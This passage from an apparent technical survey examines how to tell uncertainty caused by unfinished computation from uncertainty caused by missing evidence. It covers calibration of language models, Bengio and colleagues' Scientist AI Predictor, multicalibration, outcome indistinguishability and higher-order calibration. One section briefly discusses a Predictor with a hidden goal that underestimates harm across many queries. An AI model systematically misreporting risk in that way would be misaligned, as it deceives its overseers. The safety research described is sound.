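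Another of their examples shows that sensible probabilities can produce a terrible calibration record. They arrange statements in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one remote digit of pi determines whether the statements in a block are all true or all false. Before anyone computes the digit, 0.5 is a reasonable probability for each statement. But after a block of a billion true statements, the forecaster will have said 50% about statements that were nearly all true. A forecaster who averages over a skipped computation gets a good record only if the results vary enough from question to question.

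### Why exact posteriors are often out of reach

More training or more time would not solve the problem in general, because exact posteriors can take too much computation. Bayes' rule divides by P(*e*), the total probability of the evidence, which is a sum over every combination of the unknowns. Thirty yes-or-no unknowns have more than a billion combinations. Neyman says this sum makes exact Bayesian inference intractable, and notes that researchers in many fields rely on approximations such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, which replaces the sum with random sampling.

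A Bayesian network represents a prior compactly as a diagram in which each variable has a stated probability given the variables that point to it. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

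Approximation runs into the same obstacle, as a small construction shows. Take a logical formula with many yes-or-no variables, and suppose that we want to know whether any setting of them makes it true. Set each variable by a fair coin and flip one extra coin. An alarm sounds in two cases: if the extra coin lands heads and the formula is true, or if it lands tails and every variable is "yes". If *s* settings make the formula true, then

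P(extra coin landed heads | alarm) = s/(s + 1).

The right probability is 0 if no setting of the variables satisfies the formula and at least 0.5 if any does. We could therefore use a method that always came within 0.2 of the right probability to determine whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-hard problem.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a probability in a Bayesian network with a guaranteed error below 0.5 is NP-hard. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, as is commonly believed, no fast method can guarantee a smaller error on every network. Dan Roth showed in 1996 that computing or approximating the probability that a formula is true is intractable even for very restricted kinds of formula.

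These theorems cover only the worst case. Fast exact methods exist for many networks, including tree-shaped ones, so the theorems do not show that any particular forecast was hard to compute.

### How much one forward pass can compute

Transformers that answer at once are also limited in how many steps they can carry out in sequence. Each forward pass sends the input through a fixed number of layers and produces a token, which is a word or part of one. A longer input adds work within each layer but doesn't add layers, so the number of sequential steps stays the same. Writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, gets around this limit because each new token becomes input to the next pass. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a transformer that writes *T* such tokens can simulate any logical circuit with *T* gates.

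*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines what a network can still do without writing out its steps. One of its tasks gives a list of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60, and asks for the result of applying them in order. The task is easy if the running result is written down after each step. Without that, a fixed number of forward passes can do no better on a long enough list than guess, which succeeds one time in 60. By the averaging argument, a well-trained network would then give each of the 60 results a probability of about 1/60.

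He and colleagues trained small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote out the running result solved every length, but fell to chance when the researchers erased those steps before the final answer. Models trained to answer directly did well on short lists, but their accuracy collapsed at a length that increased with the number of layers.

Many such limits depend on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a conjecture about circuits that *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* describes as unproven. The limits also apply only to long inputs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a fixed-depth network can solve some of these step-by-step problems up to an input length that grows exponentially with its depth.

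Larger models also depend heavily on written steps. When He and colleagues erased the reasoning of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the models lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. Nobody knows the best accuracy a single pass could reach on those problems, so some of the loss may come from how the models were trained. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), models without reasoning did very poorly even on multiplication and division.

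### Calibrated confidence in mathematics

Mathematical questions are a good place to look for calibrated forecasts that come from unfinished computation, because the exact posterior for any proposed answer is 0 or 1. In an early study, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) had the language model GPT-3 answer questions from 21 arithmetic tasks without showing any working, and trained it to state its confidence in each answer. In one example, the model correctly gives 897 for 952 − 55, with a confidence of 61%.

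The training target for each type of question was the share that GPT-3 got right, so even 10 × 10 = 100 could have a low target confidence if the model got most two-digit multiplications wrong. After training on addition and subtraction, the model's confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 on a new set of questions with several correct answers, against 0.341 for a constant forecast. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, slightly worse than the constant forecast's 0.153. The model had learned something about which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, but that learning carried over unevenly to the new questions.

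Calibration can also appear without any such training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, examined base models, which are trained only to predict text. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. When the models had to answer immediately, nearly all were well calibrated, including on school and competition mathematics.

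Calibration error in these tests did not correlate with accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. So models that could do little of the mathematics were about as well calibrated as models that could do much more, as we would expect if they were averaging over the features they had not computed.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by extending the relabelling argument. If answers with 70% confidence are right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its loss by moving probability away from them. To do so, it must be able to estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. That is plausible for an immediate answer but not for one that depends on a long calculation, and the base models did lose their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned first. The explanation is partly conjectural, since the researchers fully prove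 only one of its three steps and have only partial support for the assumption that training finds every easy improvement.

Models further trained to act as assistants do less well. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models how likely they were to solve a problem before they attempted it. The stated probabilities were poorly calibrated, and on mathematics they barely separated success from failure. When a problem the model went on to solve was compared with one it failed, the solved problem had received the higher probability only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

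Part of the calibration error may come from the choice of questions. Kale selected them so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of the total. A model that solves 90% of ordinary problems and gives 90% confidence would look overconfident on that selection. As *CALIBER* (2026) points out, confidence before reasoning also has a different target from confidence afterwards, because it estimates whether the model will solve the problem rather than whether a particular answer is right.

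Kale also trained simple classifiers to predict success from the open models' internal activity before the models began to answer. The classifiers' calibration error was lower than that of the models' stated probabilities by 0.18 on factual questions and 0.20 on logical ones, but by only 0.01 on mathematics. The internal activity seems to contain usable information about the models' factual recall that their stated probabilities do not reflect, but much less about whether a calculation they have not yet done will succeed.

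## What does the Scientist AI proposal say about uncertainty from limited computation?

The proposed Scientist AI would be trained to match the exact posterior, whereas the networks discussed so far learned to match text or outcomes. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the other researchers behind the design accept that limited computation will make its answers differ from that posterior. They say much less about how to measure the difference.

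### The 2025 proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) splits the system into two parts. A world model generates theories to explain the data, and an "inference machine" uses those theories to answer questions. By Bayes' rule, each theory's weight is proportional to its prior times the probability of the data under that theory. The prior favours short theories. If it halves with every extra bit needed to write a theory down, a theory ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

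The system answers a question by averaging the theories' predictions according to these weights. If two theories have equal weight, and an action is certain to cause harm under one and certain not to under the other, the right answer is 0.5, and the doubt is empirical. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system would leave such a tie as it is, with no drive to run an experiment that would break it.

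There are too many theories to compute the average exactly, so a neural network learns to approximate it. Most of the computation then happens during training, which makes each answer quick. The approximation introduces a form of logical uncertainty that Bengio and colleagues call "computational uncertainty", because more computation would reduce it without any new data.

According to the Scientist AI proposal, a lack of confidence should appear as probabilities that are not close to 0 or 1. But limited computation can also distort the weights of the theories, as one of the proposal's examples shows. The equations of quantum physics are short and accurate, but working out what they imply for a large molecule takes a great deal of computation. A network that cannot do this will underestimate how well the equations fit the data, and will give more weight to the approximations of chemistry,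 which require less computation.

### What the Predictor approximates

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set the idea out mathematically. They start from a prior P₀ and a fixed dataset Dₙ of *n* records, which marks measured or proven facts separately from things that somebody merely claimed. The target is the posterior

Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ).

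The Predictor, written Q, answers questions. Given a statement *y* and a context *x*, it returns Q(*y* | *x*), its estimate of Pₙ(*y* | *x*). In an example from *The Case for Scientist AI*, an introduction by LawZero, the organisation developing the system, the Predictor gives a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Pₙ may be badly wrong about the weather if the prior is poor or the data are thin. But because the dataset is fixed, only better computation can close the gap between Q and Pₙ.

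Mathematical statements fit this scheme less neatly. Bengio and colleagues say that Pₙ may be 0 or 1 for program outputs, proven theorems and other deductive consequences of the data, which suggests that it is also 0 or 1 for a claim about a remote digit of pi. But their framework gives every statement its own true-or-false variable and, as they note, does not natively handle logical constraints. Garber's small language similarly left room for doubt about logic. Whether Pₙ is 0 or 1 for every claim about a digit of pi may depend on details of the prior that the paper does not specify.

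The Predictor can produce an answer in two ways. It can give the network's immediate estimate, which Bengio and colleagues compare to fast, intuitive thinking and expect to be incoherent at times. Alternatively, a trained model called the Explainer can propose other statements that bear on the query, and the system then averages over whether they are true. For one proposed statement *z*, the average is

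Q(*z* | *x*) × Q(*y* | *z*, *x*) + Q(not *z* | *x*) × Q(*y* | not *z*, *x*).

The Explainer only chooses the statements, and Q supplies all the probabilities. A good proof sketch might justify a higher probability for a conjecture than the network's first guess.

Averaging helps only if Q can evaluate the proposed statement. In the earlier example, a digit of pi selects the urn. If the Explainer proposes "the digit is odd" and Q gives that a probability of 0.5, the average for a red ball is 0.5. This matches the direct answer, although nobody has computed the digit.

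Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured this kind of agreement in seven frontier language models, none of them trained as a Scientist AI. Each question came with records, such as a news source's past accuracy. Potash asked for the direct probability and for each part of the average in separate calls, so that no answer could influence another. The direct probability and the one calculated from the parts differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, and by more for the other five models.

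A large difference between the two estimates means that at least one is wrong, and it can be detected without an answer key. A small difference does not show that the estimates are accurate. Even on questions where a model's two estimates nearly coincided, its direct answers missed the exact probability by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 in log-odds, depending on the model, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. Some of this error probably arose because many questions described the evidence only in words such as "usually", so the models had to guess the numbers.

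### The convergence assumption

The case for the Predictor's accuracy rests on an assumption about training. Let Q_t be the Predictor after *t* steps of training, and let λₙ be the distribution of the queries it will receive in use. Bengio and colleagues assume that there are tolerances δ_t, shrinking to zero, for which

λₙ(|Q_t − Pₙ| > δ_t) → 0 as *t* → ∞.

For example, the Predictor's error might exceed 0.1 on 5% of queries at one stage of training, and 0.01 on 0.5% of queries much later.

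The assumption does not specify how fast this happens. Exact posteriors can be hard even to approximate, so some queries may need an impractical amount of computation. The assumption can still hold, because it concerns a limit and allows exceptions as long as they become ever rarer. The network would presumably have to grow as training continues, since a network of fixed size may be unable to represent Pₙ. The assumption puts no bound on the error of any Predictor actually built.

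Bengio and colleagues do not assume that Q will detect when the data already imply that a statement is true or false, because establishing such implications can take a lot of computation. They say that Q approaches Pₙ only to within an error set by the compute budget and modelling restrictions, and they leave measuring this computational uncertainty to future work.

The Scientist AI proposal's safety argument also excludes harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or compute. It addresses the danger that training might produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many queries, as a system with a hidden goal might. A Predictor without that fault could still answer 0.5 to questions that its evidence settles.

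### Epistemic caution

Bengio and colleagues single out confident falsehoods as a particular concern, and they define a property called epistemic caution to exclude them. For a chosen level ρ between 0 and 1, a query counts as a failure if

Q > 1 − ρ/2 while Pₙ < 1 − ρ, or Q < ρ/2 while Pₙ > ρ.

The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of failures goes to zero as training continues. At ρ = 0.1, a failure is an answer above 0.95 when the exact posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when it is above 0.1.

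| Predictor's answer | Exact posterior | Size of error | Failure at ρ = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.37 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.13 | Yes |
| 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 | No |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | No |

The answer of 0.90 avoids failure only because ρ is small. It fails at ρ = 0.3, where the thresholds are 0.85 and 0.7. The answer of 0.50 never fails, because no ρ below 1 makes it count as confident. A Predictor that always answers 0.5 is therefore perfectly cautious at every level, without any training. If half of the statements it receives are true, it is also perfectly calibrated. No other constant answer is safe at every level. For example, a constant 0.6 fails at some level wherever the exact posterior is below 0.2.

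Scientist AI would be cautious under the convergence assumption because a failure of caution at level ρ requires an error of more than ρ/2, and the assumption makes errors of that size vanish. The assumption would also make needless hedging vanish, but the definition of caution does not require this. An experiment showing that a real Predictor was cautious would therefore provide no evidence that it had finished its computations. Bengio and colleagues note that a Predictor's hidden layers might even contain deductions that its answers do not reveal, without violating caution.

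### Would training penalise needless hedging?

For Bengio and colleagues, an accurate Predictor must be cautious and also approach Pₙ. Their training objective J must be zero when Q equals Pₙ on every query and positive otherwise. A Predictor that always answered 0.5 would have a positive J, so training would push it away from that answer.

This is a good reply for a Predictor that hedges everywhere, but it is less effective for one that hedges only where the computation is hard. Suppose J is the average squared distance from Pₙ, and a Predictor is exact on 99% of queries but outputs 0.5 on the other 1%, where the exact posterior is 0 or 1. Its J is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, the same as for a Predictor that is off by 0.05 on every query. Training could lower the first Predictor's J further only if the Predictor learned to do the missing computation.

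J must also be measurable without knowing Pₙ. The 2026 paper requires J but does not construct it. An ordinary proper score on outcomes would not be enough, because its lowest achievable value is the irreducible loss, which cannot be determined from the record of forecasts and outcomes. The objective needs a minimum known in advance, so that any loss above it measures what remains to be done.

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues point to objectives of this kind, including those of GFlowNets, a family of methods that train a network to sample items in proportion to given weights. A theory's weight is its prior times the probability it assigned to the data, and it can be calculated without summing over all the other theories. If theory A has a weight of 0.006 and theory B has a weight of 0.002, A should be three times as probable as B, so a network that gives them equal probabilities has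 a measurable error. The loss is zero only when the proportions are right for every theory.

That includes theories the network has never tried. Suppose a third theory, C, has a weight of 0.092. The exact posterior is 0.06 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.92 for C. A network that has never tried C can give 0.75 to A and 0.25 to B and still have zero loss on those two theories.

Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* calls this a missing mode and considers it the most serious kind of approximation error. Sampling from the network does not reveal the problem, because the network almost never produces a theory it assigns almost no probability. Bengio suggests searching beyond the network's own samples and including theories from the scientific literature. If that worked, the network would miss only theories that humans had also missed.

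The weights may also be inaccurate. A theory describes only some aspects of the world, so finding how probable it made the data can require an intractable sum over everything it leaves unstated. The 2025 paper suggests that the inference machine may estimate this probability itself. The measured loss would then compare the network with a target the network had helped calculate. In the quantum physics example, the loss could be low even if both the network and the target understated how well the equations fit.

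### Margins and abstention

In reply to the objection that exact posteriors are intractable, Bengio and colleagues say that their accuracy claims hold only in the limit. Short of the limit, they recommend conservative margins, and abstention when uncertainty is large. If Q is within δ of Pₙ, then

ℓ + δ < Q < *h* − δ implies ℓ < Pₙ < *h*.

Suppose that an application requires an exact posterior below 0.05, and that δ is 0.02. It should then accept only answers below 0.03.

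A known δ would also help identify the source of a hedged probability. If Q is 0.5 and δ is 0.02, the exact posterior is between 0.48 and 0.52, so the evidence leaves the question open. If δ is 0.5, the exact posterior could be anything from 0 to 1.

But the paper takes δ as given and provides no way to calculate it. Someone who assumes that δ is 0.02 when the real error is 0.4 could accept an answer of 0.02 whose exact posterior is 0.42. A wider margin makes such mistakes rarer, but nobody can say how rare without knowing the errors. A wider margin also rejects more answers, and in this application a margin of 0.05 would reject all of them.

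Bengio proposes using measured training errors to build confidence intervals. This could work where the network has the right theories with slightly wrong probabilities, but it would not account for missing theories. Bengio also suggests intervals based on repeated sampling. If the system averages over 1,000 independently sampled explanations, the standard error is at most 0.016, but this measures error relative to the average Q would reach with unlimited sampling. In the urn example, the interval would narrow around 0.5 as samples were added, even though the exact posterior was 0.8 or 0.2.

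The 2026 paper lists an estimator of the error in the Predictor's risk estimates as future work. It also suggests that the Predictor could judge statements about the value of Pₙ, although limited computation would affect those judgements too.

To withhold only unfinished answers, the system would also need an estimate of its approximation error on each query. It can return "noprediction" instead of a number, but the paper's formal rule triggers this when releasing the answer is predicted to increase harm, not when the approximation is poor. A rule that withheld every mid-range probability would discard the correct 0.5 for a coin along with the unfinished 0.5 for a digit of pi. It would also release a confident answer that was wrong because of a missing theory.

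## Can stricter forms of calibration separate the two sources?

Ordinary calibration compares only forecasts and outcomes. A tester can make it stricter by also looking at the questions, or by collecting several outcomes for the same question. Under the right conditions, either change can separate forecasts about a coin flip from forecasts about a digit of pi.

### Looking at the questions

A medical predictor can be calibrated across the whole population and still give wrong probabilities to patients with a particular medical history. Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced a stricter standard, multicalibration, in 2018. As Gopalan and Hu explain, it requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, and not just overall. If c(X) is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the condition is

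P(Y = 1 | q(X) = *v*, c(X) = 1) = *v*, for every group c in the collection and every forecast *v*.

Practical versions of the standard allow small errors. The groups can overlap, and a tester can define them by any computation on the question, so how strict the standard is depends on which computations the tester can do.

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 that the *n*th digit of pi is odd, for thousands of scattered positions *n*. A tester who can do only simple arithmetic on *n* might separately check the even positions, the multiples of seven and the positions ending in 3. Nobody knows of a simple property of a position that predicts its digit, so about half the claims in each group should be true. The forecaster would pass, however many positions the tester checked.

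A tester who can compute pi can use a better group, the positions where a pi program returns an odd digit. The forecaster gives 50% to every claim in that group, and all of them are true. Ten claims are enough to expose the problem, because if 50% were the right probability, all ten would be true only once in 1,024 times.

Nobody can do the same to a forecaster who gives 0.5 to fair coins if the tester chooses the groups before the coins land. A tester who waits until they land can group the coins that came up heads, which is the lookup-table problem again.

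Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, put such tests into a general framework. A tester receives a question with an outcome attached. The outcome is either the real one or one that a computer has drawn at random using the forecaster's probability, and the tester accepts or rejects it. The forecaster passes if, for every test in a given class,

|P(test accepts a real outcome) − P(test accepts a simulated outcome)| ≤ ε.

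For the digits of pi, one test computes the digit and accepts only outcomes that match its parity. It accepts every real outcome and half of the simulated ones, so the acceptance rates differ by 0.5. Another test accepts when the position is even and the outcome is "odd". It accepts about a quarter of each kind, so it does not distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones.

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of this standard, using the example of a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival.

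| Level | What the board can use |
|---|---|
| No access | Patients' files and outcomes |
| Sample access | The same, plus the program's forecast for each of those patients |
| Oracle access | The program's forecast for any patient the board describes |
| Code access | The program's code |

"Outcome Indistinguishability" proves that sample-access outcome indistinguishability is equivalent to multicalibration. The equivalence matches each class of tests with a closely related collection of groups, and picking out those groups takes about as much computation as running the tests.

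They also prove that a forecaster can pass without matching the true probabilities. For any class of tests at the sample-access level, some forecaster passes them all and is only about 1/ε² times as large as a single test, however complicated the process behind the outcomes is. To build one, they find a test that the current forecaster fails, use it to correct the forecasts, and repeat. Each correction brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities, so the process ends after a limited number of rounds. It stops once the forecaster passes every test, though its forecasts may still be far from the true probabilities.

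A forecaster that fails one of these tests has missed something that a computation on the question could have shown. Even if it passes them all, its remaining doubt may still come from unfinished computation of a kind that none of the tests checks for.

### Letting the tester ask further questions

With oracle access, a tester can sometimes check an answer that would take too long to compute. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to the claim that a 50-bit string has odd parity, but gives 0.99 to the same claim about the string without its last bit. The last bit changes the parity only if it is 1, so the tester can work out the answer from the 0.99 forecast and that bit. This test accepts about 99% of real outcomes but only half of those simulated from the forecast of 0.5.

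A forecaster who answered 0.5 at every length would pass that test. The tester can prevent this by computing the parity of very short strings directly, then using the forecaster's answers at each length to check the answers at the next length, so that a forecaster has to get every length right to pass.

Dwork and colleagues use such a chain for much harder problems, such as counting the sets of *k* points in a network that are all connected to one another. If this counting is as hard as computer scientists suspect, any forecaster that passes the tests must do far more computation than any of the tests requires. They conclude that people who audit risk-prediction programs should at least be able to query the program themselves, because past predictions alone support much weaker tests.

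### Calibration on every selection a computer can make

The statistician Philip Dawid had considered the most demanding version decades earlier. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), he proved that any two sequences of forecasts that meet a strong calibration criterion must agree in the long run. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes the criterion as calibration on every computable subset of the data, and the agreement as approximate, with only finitely many exceptions.

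Suppose two forecasters' probabilities are computable, and one forecaster's probability is at least 0.1 higher than the other's on infinitely many questions. A program can then select exactly those questions by comparing the two forecasts. If both forecasters were calibrated on that selection, the long-run frequency of yeses would have to match both their average forecasts, which is impossible because the averages differ by at least 0.1.

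A forecaster who computes each digit of pi and answers 0 or 1 is calibrated on every selection. Any other forecaster who meets Dawid's criterion must therefore eventually agree with those answers and cannot keep answering 0.5. But a forecaster can keep answering 0.5 for a sequence of fair coin flips and still meet the criterion. So in principle, the criterion separates the two sources for any question that a computer could settle, no matter how long the computation took.

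The agreed probabilities still depend on what evidence the forecasters may use. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid gives the example of a questionnaire that sorts offenders into nine categories by their risk of violence. If a forecaster knows only a person's category, the right probability is the frequency of violence in that category. More information would give a different probability, and Dawid concludes that no individual has a definitive risk.

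The criterion can't be used as a practical test. It concerns infinite sequences, so no finite record can show that a forecaster meets it, and it includes selections that would take longer than the age of the universe to compute. No forecaster with a fixed rule can meet it on every possible sequence. For example, if it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 0.5, the forecasts below 0.5 are too low and the rest are too high. *Calibration with Many Checking Rules*, by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra, constructs a forecasting scheme for any countable collection of selections, but a forecaster using it has to know which selections the tester will make.

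### Two outcomes for the same question

A tester who cannot do the missing computation may still be able to separate the two sources by observing each outcome twice. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that gives many X-ray scans a 50% chance of needing a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous and doctors are evenly divided on each, or half the scans clearly need a cast, the other half clearly don't, and the model cannot tell them apart. One label per scan gives a 50–50 split in both cases. Two independent doctors labeling each scan would disagree on half of them, on average, if the scans are ambiguous, but would always agree if the scans are clear.

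The general result takes only a few lines. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be two independent outcomes for the same input X, each equal to 1 with probability p*(X). For a given X, both have mean p*, and because they are independent,

E[(Y₁ − q)(Y₂ − q) | X] = (p* − q)².

Now average over all the inputs that receive the forecast q. If the forecaster is calibrated, Y₁ and Y₂ both have mean q within this group, so the left side becomes their covariance. The true probabilities p* also average to q, so the right side becomes their variance:

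Cov(Y₁, Y₂ | q) = Var(p* | q).

This variance is the group's grouping loss. The two outcomes in a pair can covary even though they are independent given the input, because they share an input whose true probability may be above or below the forecast.

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to heads for every coin in two bags. All the coins in the first bag are fair. In the second, half land heads 90% of the time and half 10%, and the forecaster cannot tell which is which. If someone flips each coin twice, the chance of two heads for a coin from the second bag is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41. The table also includes a pair of answers to the same question about a digit of pi.

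| What the forecaster gives 0.5 to | Both yes | One yes, one no | Both no | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
| Coins of opposite bias | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16 |
| Remote digits of pi being odd | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 |

With 1,000 pairs of fair flips, luck typically moves the estimate by less than 0.01, so a result of 0.16 would leave little doubt about which bag the coins came from. In the quiz with numbered cards, the average covariance would be 0.17 in world B and 0 in world A, provided each repeat in world A is a fresh draw from the urn. The tester could estimate it without dividing anything by 30. Pairs also give an estimate of the whole grouping loss, whereas splitting cases by their features gives only a lower bound.

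Johnson and colleagues use pairs to train a model to report this spread. The model predicts one outcome, then predicts the other after seeing the first. If a coin is known to be fair, seeing one flip should not change the prediction for the next. For a coin from the bag of biased coins, seeing one head should raise the predicted probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. The estimated variance is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, as before. They call a model second-order calibrated if both its probabilities and its reported variances are right on average within groups of inputs it does not distinguish, and they prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs.

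Ordinary training does not reward a model for reporting the spread correctly. A proper score rewards a model, on average, for reporting the true probabilities. As the blog post *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty* explains, Viktor Bengs and colleagues showed that no loss function does the same for the spread in the usual setting, where each input has one outcome.

Even the right variance leaves some cases unresolved. Suppose the forecast is always 0.5, and the true probability is 0.2 on half the questions and 0.8 on the other half. The variance of the true probability is 0.09. It is also 0.09 if the true probability is 0 on 18% of the questions, 1 on another 18% and 0.5 on the remaining 64%. The forecast equals the true probability on none of the questions in the first case and on 64% of them in the second. Two or three outcomes per question have the same distribution in both cases,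 but four outcomes per question all agree 41% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second.

Ahdritz and colleagues therefore extend the idea to any number *k* of outcomes per input. Their higher-order calibration requires a model to predict the full distribution of true probabilities among the inputs it treats alike. With *k* outcomes, a tester can recover the first *k* moments of that distribution (the averages of p*, p*² and so on), and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*.

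### Experiments with repeated outcomes

Johnson and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs. At least 50 people had assigned each photograph to one of ten categories, and the models had to predict what share of people chose each category. Because each photograph had many labels, the researchers could compare a model's estimate of its own squared error with the actual error. They made a harder version of the task by adding categories and scrambling the pixels in the middle of each photograph.

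| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Assuming that each picture has one fixed label | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

The eight networks' predictions differed no more on the harder version, although their error almost tripled. Networks that share a weakness can agree and all be wrong, so their agreement is poor evidence that a hedged probability is correct.

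In another experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained a small transformer to make true statements about digits of pi, such as whether a digit is even or how its name is spelled. The training data covered early digits more often than later ones. Many true statements describe the same digit, so a low probability for one of them is weak evidence that the model doubts it. The researchers therefore divided the model's probability for a statement by the probability it gave that statement after being shown it as someone else's answer.

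The model had not learned digit 2,506. Its probability of saying that this digit was even rose from 2.5% to 4.8% after peeking, a before-to-after ratio of 0.53. For a statement that spelled the digit as "three", the ratio was 0.07. These ratios are close to the 0.5 and 0.1 expected from a model that knows nothing about the digit. In a calibrated model, the share of false statements is at most one minus the average ratio. The trained model usually stayed within this limit, though some of its ratios exceeded 1, which is impossible under perfect calibration.

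Ahdritz and colleagues also used CIFAR-10H. They took a network trained on one label per picture and adjusted its estimates using several human labels for each of 5,000 pictures. Its estimates of how much people disagreed became more accurate with more labels per picture, and using more than two clearly helped. The pictures where most of the doubt came from the model tended to show objects from unusual angles or in tight crops, and people recognised them easily. The pictures where most of the doubt came from human disagreement were mainly low-quality or ambiguous.

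Pairs can also correct the spread that an existing model reports. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) deliberately undertrained 20 networks on simulated data, so that their disagreement had a correlation of only 0.10 with the true spread. A correction based on 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74 and reduced the second-order calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04.

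The researchers then used 300 real labelling tasks about weather, each with 20 votes, and tried to identify the tasks on which two new workers would disagree. The top 5% of tasks in their method's ranking produced 46.4 disagreements per 100, compared with 30.9 for a method that corrected only the probabilities and 49.8 for the best possible ranking. They had constructed the model's scores to be hard for simpler methods, so the advantage may be smaller on ordinary data.

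### What a repeat can and cannot show

Many events happen only once. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes, which occur once per patient. Rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 is another example. A tester can look for similar patients or days, but then has to assume that they all have the same true probability.

Where repeats are possible, the result depends on what stays fixed between them. If a tester looks at the same face-down card twice, the colours always agree, so the covariance is 0.25, as for the digits of pi, even though the doubt about the card comes entirely from missing evidence. To get the correct value of 0, the tester would have to reshuffle the pack before the second look, so that everything the evidence leaves open could change.

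Johnson and colleagues used this in a simulated game in which players can cross a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. They trained a transformer on pairs of routes by experts who could see the patch, which was in the same place for both routes in a pair. The transformer could see the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the method rejected routes across the lake and kept those that went around it. That is useful, but the method detected missing evidence, and no amount of computation would have revealed the patch.

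A gap can also come from too little training data. The transformer that had not learned digit 2,506 could have closed the gap by seeing more statements about that digit or by running an algorithm for pi. The pairs give the same result whichever remedy is available. The 20 undertrained networks had all seen the same 24 examples, and a reasoner with unlimited computation but only those examples would also have been unsure. The exact posterior given those examples therefore differs from the true probability p*, and some of the measured gap is empirical uncertainty.

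### Doubt that no feasible test can expose

Cryptography provides questions that published information settles but that no practical forecaster or tester can answer. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. An efficient program given one of its outputs has at most a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though modern cryptography relies on them. If they exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a much longer string that no efficient test can tell from coin flips.

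Suppose someone picks a random 256-bit seed, runs a generator whose code is public, and publishes a million bits of output one at a time. A forecaster predicts each bit after seeing all the earlier ones. The seed determines the whole string, so the string has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy. This entropy equals the expected total log score of a forecaster who always gives the exact posterior. Therefore, at most 2,560 of the million bits can have an average uncertainty of a tenth of a bit or more, given the bits before them. For nearly all the others, the exact posterior is usually close to 0 or 1, and a reasoner with unlimited computation could find it by trying every seed.

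An efficient forecaster can do no better than 0.5, apart from a negligible advantage, and no efficient test can show that this answer is inadequate. Suppose a test could pick out a tenth of the positions in advance, and 60% of the bits there were 1. A forecaster could run the same test and guess 1 at those positions. It would then be right noticeably more than half the time, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out. Access to the forecaster's code would not help the tester, because the code only says to answer 0.5. (Strictly, the definition concerns what happens as seeds get longer, so the 256-bit seed is only an illustration.)

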